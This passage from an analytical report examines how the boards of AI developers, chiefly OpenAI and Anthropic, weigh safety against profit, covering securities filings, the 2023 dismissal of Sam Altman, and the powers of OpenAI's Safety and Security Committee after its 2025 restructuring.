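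| Interview | Embarrassment, and a lawsuit if it misleads investors | Brian Israel on Anthropic's legal form |
| Launch-day remarks | Much the same, though courts expect some exaggeration | Dario Amodei on pacing |

This ranking works best for facts, such as the date a company delayed a project. Statements about duties are often descriptions or promises, which are much harder to prove false. A witness can leave out half of an organization's work when describing it without committing perjury, and a promise is fraudulent only if the speaker did not mean to keep it when making it.

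Lawyers draft securities filings and rehearse witnesses, so filings and testimony may be accurate about events but still reveal little about what a director privately believes. An unprepared answer in an interview may reveal more, although the speaker faces weaker legal consequences if it is untrue.

### Bret Taylor on who "ensures safety"

Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and its PBC, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the PBC "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

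Critics can read this as evidence that the chairman has forgotten half of the nonprofit's job, because OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general also make the Foundation responsible for overseeing the PBC's work on safety and security. The Foundation's hiring fits that reading. By September 2026 it had recruited several people for grantmaking and general operations, but Not For Private Gain could find none hired for oversight. The Foundation also had no chief executive.

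The best defense of Taylor is that he was describing a sensible division of labor. The people who train, test and monitor the models work for the PBC, and a committee of part-time directors could not do that work. Similarly, an aviation regulator oversees safety while airlines maintain their aircraft. The PBC's directors must also consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters, so Taylor could say that the PBC ensures safety without implying that it puts profit first.

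At the trial, Musk was accusing OpenAI of emptying a charity to benefit investors, so a witness for OpenAI had good reason to talk about the grants the nonprofit's stake would fund. In the same trial, Zico Kolter described the Foundation's safety committee as an active supervisor.

This defense convincingly answers the charge that Taylor misdescribed OpenAI, but it answers the worry about oversight less convincingly. He leads the board that is supposed to check the PBC's safety work, and he may not ask enough questions if he assumes that the PBC has safety under control. Two short phrases can't show whether he assumes this, because an answer in court depends heavily on the question.

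OpenAI probably has better evidence than testimony. The agreements require directors who sit on both boards to attend annual training on the duties they owe to each. The training materials would show what directors are told about how the two roles differ, and nobody wrote them to persuade a jury. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain how these directors handle conflicts between the two roles, and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer. If one legal team advises both boards, the directors may hear only one account of what the nonprofit should demand.

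### The word "safely" in OpenAI's tax filings

American charities describe their mission in Form 990, a public annual tax return. In February 2026 a scholar of nonprofit accountability wrote in The Conversation that OpenAI had changed its description. In its returns for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI said its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, filed in late 2025, it said its mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

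The new version drops "safely" and the phrase about financial return. The scholar concluded that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of product safety. The article also argues that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither organization's mission mentions it.

The article includes no direct reply from OpenAI, but it quotes the company's website, where OpenAI says its mission requires "simultaneously advancing AI's capability, safety, and positive impact in the world". OpenAI at least assures readers that it still considers safety part of the mission, and it places safety beside capability as one of several goals to advance together.

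The history of the wording gives OpenAI a stronger defense. Its charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, already defined the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The 2024 tax return therefore adopted language OpenAI had used for years, including years when its returns still said "safely". The charter also has its own section on safety, and the agreements with the attorneys general require the PBC to adopt the charter as its guide to carrying out the mission.

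In its charter, OpenAI makes an unusually demanding promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by this promise and to explain how it would carry it out.

The change in the tax form also removed no legal duty. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, shortly before the new return became public, the PBC's charter gained a rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety and security. OpenAI therefore dropped a word about safety from its tax form at about the time it accepted a stricter safety rule in its charter, which is the document a court would enforce.

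But the scholar's argument is stronger under that rule, because directors who must think only of the mission depend more on how it is worded. If the mission is AI that "safely benefits humanity", safety is a condition, so a dangerous product fails the mission however useful it is. If the mission is that AGI "benefits all of humanity", a director can argue that a risky release is worth it because the model will also speed up medical research. The new wording does not require that conclusion, and a catastrophe would plainly not benefit humanity. But the wording does make the trade-off easier to defend in good faith without mentioning profit.

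A comparison with Anthropic suggests that a single word is weak evidence of a company's priorities. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic's 2021 charter committed it to develop AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead. Neither version of this statement of purpose contains the word "safe", although "responsibly" partly overlaps with it in meaning. OpenAI's deletion therefore does not by itself prove that it abandoned safety.

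### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, states the directors' duty on its cover page. Anthropic says it must balance the three interests named in the Delaware statute (stockholders' interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its public benefit), but doesn't rank them. Bercea reports in *Anthropic IPO* that the company amended the document three times before issuing a final prospectus dated November 18. Some of the October wording may therefore have changed.

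The cover page describes a requirement, whereas Brian Israel told TIME in 2024 that the legal form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Both descriptions can be accurate, because directors must weigh all three interests but can reach almost any result. The audiences also differed, as Israel had clients to reassure and Anthropic had to warn investors in 2026 that the board might disappoint them.

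According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, Anthropic explicitly warns that its board might not resolve conflicts among the three interests in favor of shareholders. The company also cites the statute's protection for directors who make informed, disinterested decisions. Directors who read this have little reason to think that delaying a model for safety would make them liable for damages.

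In a draft of the filing that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic went further, saying its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as The Straits Times reported. Directors of an ordinary corporation usually defend an expensive precaution by saying that it will pay off eventually. By including long-term interests, Anthropic told investors that its board might choose the precaution even if it never pays off.

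A Delaware decision from earlier in 2026 gives this reading some support. According to CNA, the judge ruled that directors of a PBC, unlike those of an ordinary corporation, need not get the highest reasonable price when they sell the company. There are still very few cases of this kind. Etsy, an online marketplace, said in 2017 that legal uncertainty was one of its reasons for not becoming a PBC.

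Still, a company loses very little by warning investors about something that never happens, but it may have to pay damages if it fails to warn them about something that does. Lawyers therefore include almost every danger they can think of. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, a skeptical Los Angeles Times column, reports that Anthropic's preliminary prospectus has nearly 100 pages of risk factors, including that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". Anthropic also says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve its "Company Purpose", a term the columnist found 42 times in 318 pages. Anthropic declined to comment, citing the rules that restrict what companies can say before a listing.

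Two critics drew nearly opposite conclusions from the tone of this document. The columnist saw a company warning that it was playing with fire to make billions. The commentator thezvi thought Anthropic was trying to sound as normal as possible and was downplaying both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Parts of the filings support each view. Anthropic describes safety and capability as "mutually reinforcing", which suggests that its caution doesn't hurt investors. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic also says its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals.

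Anthropic's statements about its past decisions are better evidence than its warnings, because investors can sue over a false account of the past. In the September draft, it said it had chosen not to build "certain commercially attractive offerings", such as image and video generators, so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. This was a sacrifice of some kind, but the reason is mixed, since a company that earns its money from coding tools might have skipped video for purely commercial reasons.

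### Would Anthropic slow down alone?

A duty to balance safety and profit is hardest to meet when a company must decide whether to slow down while rivals continue. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of its directors, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the industry to control how fast it develops the most capable models.

In its October filing, Anthropic was more guarded about what it would do alone. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let in outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but it regards the rest of the proposal as useless unless the whole industry takes part. He also says the core of Anthropic's business plan is using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If the directors accept that view, they may think falling behind would harm the mission as well as the share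 price. They could then refuse to slow down and sincerely say they had put the public first.

On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei sounded much firmer. He said the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems and take whatever time it needed to be confident that they were safe and that people could still control them. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, in a message that Hindustan Times quoted. This did not stop investors from buying, and the shares rose more than 34% that day.

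The two positions are compatible if they concern different things. The filing, as thezvi describes it, is about slowing the industry's progress, which one company can't do alone. Amodei's promise is about finishing the safety work on Anthropic's own models. Anthropic could keep that promise without other companies' cooperation and still develop models as fast as its own safety standards allow.

They are harder to reconcile in the most important case, when a rival is about to release a stronger model and Anthropic's testers are almost satisfied. Fear of losing to a rival is a form of business pressure, and Anthropic has told investors that such a loss would badly damage the company. Amodei said Anthropic would wait. But "confidence" is a matter of judgment, and under the same pressure executives could come to believe they already have enough of it.

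His promise also goes beyond what Anthropic's charter requires. OpenAI's directors must disregard stockholders' financial interests on safety matters, but Anthropic's directors must weigh them. They could lawfully keep the promise by giving safety overwhelming weight, but not by refusing to consider stockholders at all. A chief executive's speech does not bind the board, so directors who later weighed the interests differently would not breach any duty merely by contradicting him.

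On November 30, in a second part of the essay, Amodei said Anthropic itself had put off pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a large model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make later models more capable. Amodei asked Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

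Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining begins. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough, and it continued to release products in the meantime. The post also notes that the October filing disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors before Amodei presented it to the public as an act of leadership. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Under the ranking, the essay alone would be weak evidence of a delay, but the filing makes it credible.

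The filing does not establish that concern for the public caused the delay. Model weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property, and the board of an ordinary software company would also postpone a project to protect such property from theft. It is also unclear whether the directors or the executives made the decision. The delay had no obvious cost to shareholders. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds were due to buy the stock that day anyway.

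On the same day, Altman and Brockman signed a statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than any human, than lose control of it. According to Tech Trenches, they asked other developers to make the same commitment but gave no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. Altman sits on OpenAI's board, so this too is a director's account of his priorities. It is less informative than Anthropic's delay because nobody can yet tell what would count as breaking the promise.

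### Oversight at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

Boards of ordinary corporations have less reason to talk about balancing safety against profit. When stockholders ask about AI, these boards usually describe their oversight, explaining which directors receive reports about the risk. They give these answers in the proxy statement, the document a company sends to stockholders before they vote. Securities law also forbids false statements there, so the answers carry as much weight as statements in a prospectus.

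At Alphabet's 2024 annual meeting, the investment firm Trillium Asset Management proposed amending the charter of the board's audit and compliance committee to make the committee explicitly responsible for overseeing AI. The board opposed the proposal, saying its existing arrangements covered AI oversight. The proposal had no realistic chance of passing because Alphabet's founders hold most of the votes.

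Microsoft's board gave a similar answer in 2023, when Arjuna Capital, another investment firm, asked for a report on the risks of misinformation produced with generative AI. The directors recommended voting against the proposal, pointing to the company's existing work and reporting. About 21% of the votes supported it. Microsoft has separately said that its board's environmental, social and public policy committee oversees its policies on responsible AI.

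Both boards thus accepted responsibility for AI risk and described what their oversight duty requires. Neither told investors what the directors would give up if they received a warning shortly before a profitable launch. An ordinary board would be unwise to volunteer that it might sacrifice long-term profit, so its silence is weak evidence of what its members think.

Google has since moved closer to what Trillium wanted. In September 2026 it signed the White House accord, which includes a promise of an independent board committee for AI. The promise is voluntary, but it is more specific about directors' work than anything Alphabet's board was willing to put in the committee's charter two years earlier.

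A company's assurance that stockholders need not intervene should not end the inquiry, because the danger can still become expensive. Meta is an example, though its case was not about catastrophic AI risk. For years the company resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about that subject, The Straits Times reports.

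### Why even a good survey would say little

A neutral questionnaire would avoid many of these problems, because every director would answer the same question for the same purpose. But AI companies have very few directors. The following invented numbers illustrate the difficulty.

Suppose a researcher writes to all 40 directors of a group of AI developers and 12 reply. Six say the law allows them to put safety before profit even if stockholders never recover the cost, and six say it does not. The best estimate is that half of the 40 directors hold each view. The usual 95% margin of error is

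1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 12) × √(28 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.24, or 24 percentage points.

The first square root reflects the even split and the 12 replies. The second is the finite-population correction, which reduces the margin from 28 points to 24 because the 12 directors who replied are a large part of a group of 40. The true share could still plausibly lie anywhere from 26% to 74%, or between about 10 and 30 of the 40 directors. The formula is only approximate for a sample this small.

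It also assumes that the 12 who replied were a random selection, which they almost certainly were not. Directors who are proud of their company's safety work may be more willing to answer, for example. Without assumptions about the 28 who did not reply, anywhere from six to 34 of the 40 could believe that the law lets them put safety first.

Reducing the margin to 10 points would take 29 replies, a response rate of 73%. The Swedish survey of directors achieved 37%.

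A comparison between companies would be even less precise. If 20 of the 40 directors served at PBCs and 20 at ordinary corporations, and six in each group replied, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 49 percentage points. The survey could then miss even a large effect of legal form.

Directors would also find it hard to stay anonymous. Anthropic's board has seven seats, so a reader who knew a respondent's company and profession could often guess who it was. A stockholder's lawyer might later demand the answers as evidence of what the directors believed when they approved a release. The company's lawyers would probably tell directors either to decline or to repeat the wording of the latest filing.

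## OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive in 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used a board's strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, against the wishes of almost everyone with money in the company. For four days they resisted pressure to reinstate him, and then they gave in. Several of the people involved have since testified under oath, so outsiders probably know more about this decision than about any other by an AI developer's board.

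### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 it formed a "capped-profit" subsidiary to raise more money than donors would give. Investors and employees could earn up to a certain multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion.

The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and chose their own successors. As far as Fried and Reiter can tell, their only obligation was to the nonprofit's mission of building AGI that is safe and benefits all of humanity. Every investor received a written warning that the mission took precedence over profit and that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the directors were allowed to have a financial interest in the company, and the independent directors had none.

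These directors therefore had more legal freedom to sacrifice profit than the directors of a public benefit corporation, who must at least weigh it. Investors also could not vote them out.

The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair and OpenAI's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked for the company. The independent directors were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Several other directors had recently left. Sutskever had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year, but did not think it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

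### The memo

Sutskever took his concerns to the independent directors, who asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. Its first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear".

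Much of the evidence consisted of screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her claims with the other people involved. He said under questioning that doing so "didn't occur" to him, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

On November 16, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), which describes testimony and exhibits from the *Musk v. Altman* trial. The directors announced the dismissal the next day.

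| Date | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, November 17 | The board tells Altman in a video call at noon and removes Brockman as chair. Microsoft hears only moments before. Brockman resigns from the company. | Company announcement; press accounts cited by Fried and Reiter |
| Saturday, November 18 | Microsoft and other investors press the board to bring Altman back. OpenAI's executives negotiate with the directors. | Press accounts cited by Fried and Reiter |
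| That weekend | The directors and Anthropic's leaders discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. | Sworn testimony by Sutskever |
| Sunday, November 19 | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft says it will hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues. | Press accounts and Microsoft's statement, cited by Fried and Reiter |
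| Monday, November 20 | About 700 of 770 employees threaten to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigns and Altman returns. Murati and Sutskever sign. | Press accounts cited by Fried and Reiter |
| November 21–22 | The board agrees to rehire Altman. Every director except D'Angelo leaves the board, and two outsiders join it. | Company summary; press accounts cited by Fried and Reiter |

### Candor or safety?

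In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work. It gave no examples and did not cite safety as a reason for the dismissal.

The directors' testimony in 2026 fits that explanation. Toner said there was "no single cause" but a pattern of behavior concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (Piedmont Exedra). Field reports that Altman had allegedly lied or left things out about subjects including OpenAI's safety processes, his ownership stake in its startup fund, and the release of ChatGPT.

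Altman denied in court that he is dishonest. He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little justification for it, according to Quartz (2026). The jury in Musk's lawsuit decided only that Musk had sued too late, so no court has ruled on whether Altman misled his directors.

One of the accusations was directly about safety. In his memo, Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about a colleague's opinion on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before a safety review board. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said if Altman had released the model without a review and falsely told others it needed none, a nonprofit's board could not accept this even if the model proved safe. But Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed or whether Altman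 had opposed a review.

Murati, who supplied much of the evidence, testified that her own concerns were "completely management related". The evidence as a whole best fits a dispute about candor, which some directors cared about because of safety. Part-time directors cannot judge whether a model is dangerous if they don't believe the chief executive. McCauley said that the nonprofit structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed, and that doubts about its oversight were growing when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

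No public evidence shows that the directors dismissed Altman to delay or stop a particular model. An ordinary board might also dismiss a chief executive it no longer believed, so the dismissal alone doesn't prove that OpenAI's mission changed a decision. The directors' refusal to back down over the weekend is better evidence that it did.

### Could the mission justify destroying the company?

After the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused them of breaching their fiduciary duties and said it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Fried and Reiter take this exchange from The New York Times and do not name the director. Sutskever testified that Toner said something similar,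 even more directly, at a meeting with the executives.

Toner described the law more accurately than Kwon did. A nonprofit's directors may let a subsidiary fail if keeping it in business would defeat the nonprofit's purpose. But the duty of care required OpenAI's directors to have good grounds for thinking that humanity would be better off without the company.

Those grounds were weak in November 2023. If OpenAI had collapsed, much of its staff would have gone to Microsoft and continued the same work without a nonprofit overseeing them. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

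The merger with Anthropic would have been a less destructive option. Sutskever opposed it, but he remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", especially Toner. He did not know which side had suggested it. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday the board told employees that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". By then the directors had rejected demands from their largest investor, other shareholders and their own executives. Directors of an ordinary corporation would have found those refusals very hard to justify, and stockholders could have voted them out. For those few days, OpenAI's unusual structure affected what its board was willing to do.

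### What reversed the decision

No investor or employee had the legal power to remove the directors. But the employees could leave, and an AI developer is worth little without the people who build its models. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave credible, because they could move together and keep working for Altman. The number of signatures soon passed 750, according to Field.

The employees also had money at stake. According to press reports at the time, they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The venture capital firm leading the deal, Thrive Capital, was also campaigning for Altman's return. Employees who expected to sell had a strong reason to want the crisis over before the buyers could withdraw.

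Some signed for other reasons. According to a report carried by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, told the jury she signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, and denied worrying about his shares. He still owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

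The board made the employees' choice easier by explaining little. McCauley said the directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". The board responded with general statements about transparency. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

Murati could have made the directors' case for them. She texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive, but Toner complained that Murati would not tell her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati was the first person to sign the employees' letter.

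The timing suggests that pressure from the staff mattered most. The directors held out against Microsoft and the other investors from Friday to Monday, but gave in within about two days of the staff's letter. Microsoft seems to have influenced the directors more by offering OpenAI's employees jobs than by objecting to the dismissal.

### The law firm's review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024, when Altman also rejoined the board.

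By this account, the November announcement accurately described the directors' decision and their reasons. They acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because they thought OpenAI had unsafe products, was developing them too fast, was in financial trouble or had misled outsiders. They moved quickly and did not warn important people, make a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns. They expected the change to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

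The summary confirms that the directors had lost trust in Altman, but it does not establish whether he had misled them or whether they had good reason to distrust him. The finding that his conduct did not mandate removal leaves open whether removal was justified, because a board may dismiss a chief executive without being required to. The "loss of trust" could also include a director's distrust of Altman's reports on safety reviews.

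OpenAI did not publish the investigators' report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. The summary omits the interviews and the assessment of each accusation, so the public has only the company's account of what the outside inquiry found. The committee had a reason to prefer a mild conclusion, because a finding that Altman had lied would have made it awkward to keep him. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two directors who joined after the reversal. He also testified that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

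### Was the board powerless, careless or dangerous?

The directors who agreed to leave won concessions in return. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman stayed off the board for more than three months, and Brockman lost his place on it. Skeptics therefore go slightly too far when they see the reversal as proof that a board's formal power is worthless against staff and capital. But the directors could not make anyone work for them, and no change in their legal rights would have fixed that.

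The evidence that the board used its power badly is stronger, because it comes from one of the directors as well as from the review. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced". But the directors had a reason to hurry, since a full inquiry would have alerted Altman. He had already discussed with Sutskever whether Toner should leave the board, after she published a paper that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and her departure might have ended the majority against him. The directors had less excuse for not preparing a detailed explanation or confirming beforehand that Murati would defend the decision. Even a well-prepared board might have lost, since Microsoft's offer and the share sale would still have given employees reasons to side with Altman.

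The directors did endanger investors, as Fried and Reiter argue, although OpenAI survived and its valuation had grown about tenfold by 2026. Their claim that the directors also endangered safety is harder to show. Fried and Reiter point to the later departures of Sutskever and Murati, but Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, and Murati's stated complaints were about management.

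Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's safety leaders, quit in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", TIME reported. Campbell, a former employee, testified that OpenAI closed two safety teams and that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. But she also said that the company had been turning from research toward products during her years there, so some of these changes might have happened even if the board had never challenged Altman.

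## OpenAI's safety committee since the 2025 restructuring

In 2023 OpenAI's directors used their most drastic power by dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has a narrower power, to hold back a model, which should be easier to use because it doesn't require dismissing anyone or putting the whole company at risk.

OpenAI's board set up the committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member. He left it that September, when OpenAI named four members: the chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, who had kept his board seat after the 2023 crisis; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. In September 2026 D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were also directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC) that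 builds the models.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI could not safely restructure while the attorneys general of Delaware and California might oppose it. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plan for just over a year. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that state law makes her the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". On October 28, 2025, she announced that she would not object, and listed her conditions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had reached an agreement with OpenAI on similar terms, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), dated the day before.

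The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the PBC's directors as long as it holds special Class N shares, which only its own board can decide to give up. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to any change that would weaken its rights. This could matter soon because OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public by 2027. The notice gives Bonta time to go to court, but he cannot veto the change himself.

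The rule to consider only the mission on safety and security issues applies to the PBC's directors and the SSC's members. It does not mention the executives and engineers who decide how to run a test or whether to restart one, so it may never apply when staff handle a danger themselves.

The agreement also does not define "safety and security". Suppose the PBC's board has to decide whether to spend three weeks and $50 million rebuilding a test environment. The directors cannot consider the cost to stockholders if this is a safety matter, but they must weigh it against the public's interests if it is a budget matter. The directors themselves will often decide which it is.

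The SSC's right to approve decisions comes from a separate contract between the PBC and the Foundation. Under the agreement with Bonta, that contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, in line with how the committee already worked. OpenAI must send the contract to Bonta's office but had not published it as of September 2026. The 2024 board resolution setting out the committee's authority was not public either. The public therefore knows that the SSC can refuse some actions, but not which ones or whether the company must ask before acting.

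The committee can also order the PBC to reduce a risk. It can halt a release even if the release meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so it does more than check whether staff followed company policy. The Foundation must notify Bonta before materially changing the committee's authority, which implies that the Foundation's board can make such changes.

The SSC's chair cannot be a director of the PBC, but he may attend all meetings of its board and the board's committees. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, and any further information they get about safety. This access may be worth as much as the power to halt a release, because a chair who hears about a plan months in advance can object before the company has spent much money on it.

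The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers jointly provide the annual training for directors who sit on both boards. This means a company employee helps teach directors their duties to the charity that supervises the company. The outside lawyers' involvement makes this less worrying, but the agreement doesn't specify who chooses them.

The PBC must publish a report at least once a year showing progress toward the mission. Any dispute over the agreement goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

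Advocates who had campaigned against the restructuring called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the original plan in their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025). Praise from opponents is decent evidence that the attorneys general won real concessions, at least in the written terms.

### The two delays

The main evidence that the SSC uses its power is still Kolter's sworn testimony of May 12, 2026, which Not For Private Gain quoted from the trial transcript. He testified that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more data before a final review, all without pushback. By his account, the committee conducts a final review of at least some models, and staff cannot simply send it incomplete test results and carry on. The informal delays may be better evidence of real supervision than the formal ones because they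 suggest that members read what they receive and notice what is missing, though they could also mean only that staff sent the paperwork late.

Kolter spoke of requesting delays, although the committee has the power to require them. A request that the company accepts at once does not test that power. Executives may have agreed because they respected the committee's authority, or because waiting a few days barely affected their plans. The quoted testimony does not identify the models or the length of the delays.

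It doesn't give dates either. The SSC had existed for more than a year before the restructuring, so one or both delays may have come before the agreements. In that case, the committee could already influence releases, and the attorneys general would deserve credit only for preserving an arrangement that worked.

### Nine directors with two jobs

On September 9, 2026, the Foundation appointed to its board Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI years earlier. He and Kolter are the only two of its 11 directors who do not also sit on the PBC's board.

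*OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by advocates who had written to Bonta about the board in May, credited OpenAI with meeting the minimum requirement but not its intent. It described Christiano's appointment as an apparent public relations move during an uproar over safety. The timing makes this plausible, but OpenAI appointed him seven weeks before the deadline, and whatever its reasons, he knows far more about the dangers of advanced AI than most company directors do.

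Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, not serve on the PBC's board. California's condition is less clear, because it calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed. If "current" means the directors of October 2025, one of them should have left the PBC's board, which would have reduced the overlap between the boards more than adding a newcomer did. But even the critics behind the scorecard treat the requirement as met, and Bonta does not appear to have objected.

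The overlap matters most when the Foundation has to act against the PBC. If a simple majority of the Foundation's directors is enough, removing a PBC director takes six of 11 votes. Kolter and Christiano would have to persuade four colleagues, all of whom sit on the PBC board themselves. Foundation directors who also sit on the PBC board could also form a majority without anyone else and narrow the SSC's authority, after notifying Bonta.

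Some overlap can help because directors who sit on the PBC's board hear about its plans directly, whereas the 2023 directors complained that they could not rely on what the chief executive told them. The PBC's directors must also consider only the mission when they decide safety matters, so a director with two seats should, in principle, reach the same answer in both meetings. But the same people decide whether something counts as a safety matter, and they would have to admit their own mistakes if the PBC's board had missed a danger.

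Some directors also have business reasons to want OpenAI to grow. In September 2026, before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, a major OpenAI customer.

*OpenAI Report Card*, citing evidence from the Musk case, adds that D'Angelo, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the agreement with Bonta. A director can deal with this conflict by staying out of the vote on the contract, but the conflict is harder to avoid when the SSC considers slowing down a model, because a company that trains less may need fewer chips. This weakens the claim that the committee is independent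 of the business it reviews, though it doesn't prove that any director has put an investment before safety.

The SSC has no publicly known staff of its own, and without staff it depends more on its members' time and independence. At the trial, Kolter confirmed that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. Taylor indicated, in response to a lawyer's question, that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research.

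The committee may still be able to get help from the company. The PBC must give the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

The agreement doesn't mention staff for the SSC, though *OpenAI Report Card* reads it as creating a duty to staff the committee properly. The PBC must provide what the Foundation reasonably requires, so if the Foundation's directors never ask for investigators, the PBC probably hasn't broken a promise by not supplying them.

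### What staff knew before the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that a warning can circulate inside OpenAI for a long time without leading to a decision to stop, though the technical failures behind the attack have received the most attention.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
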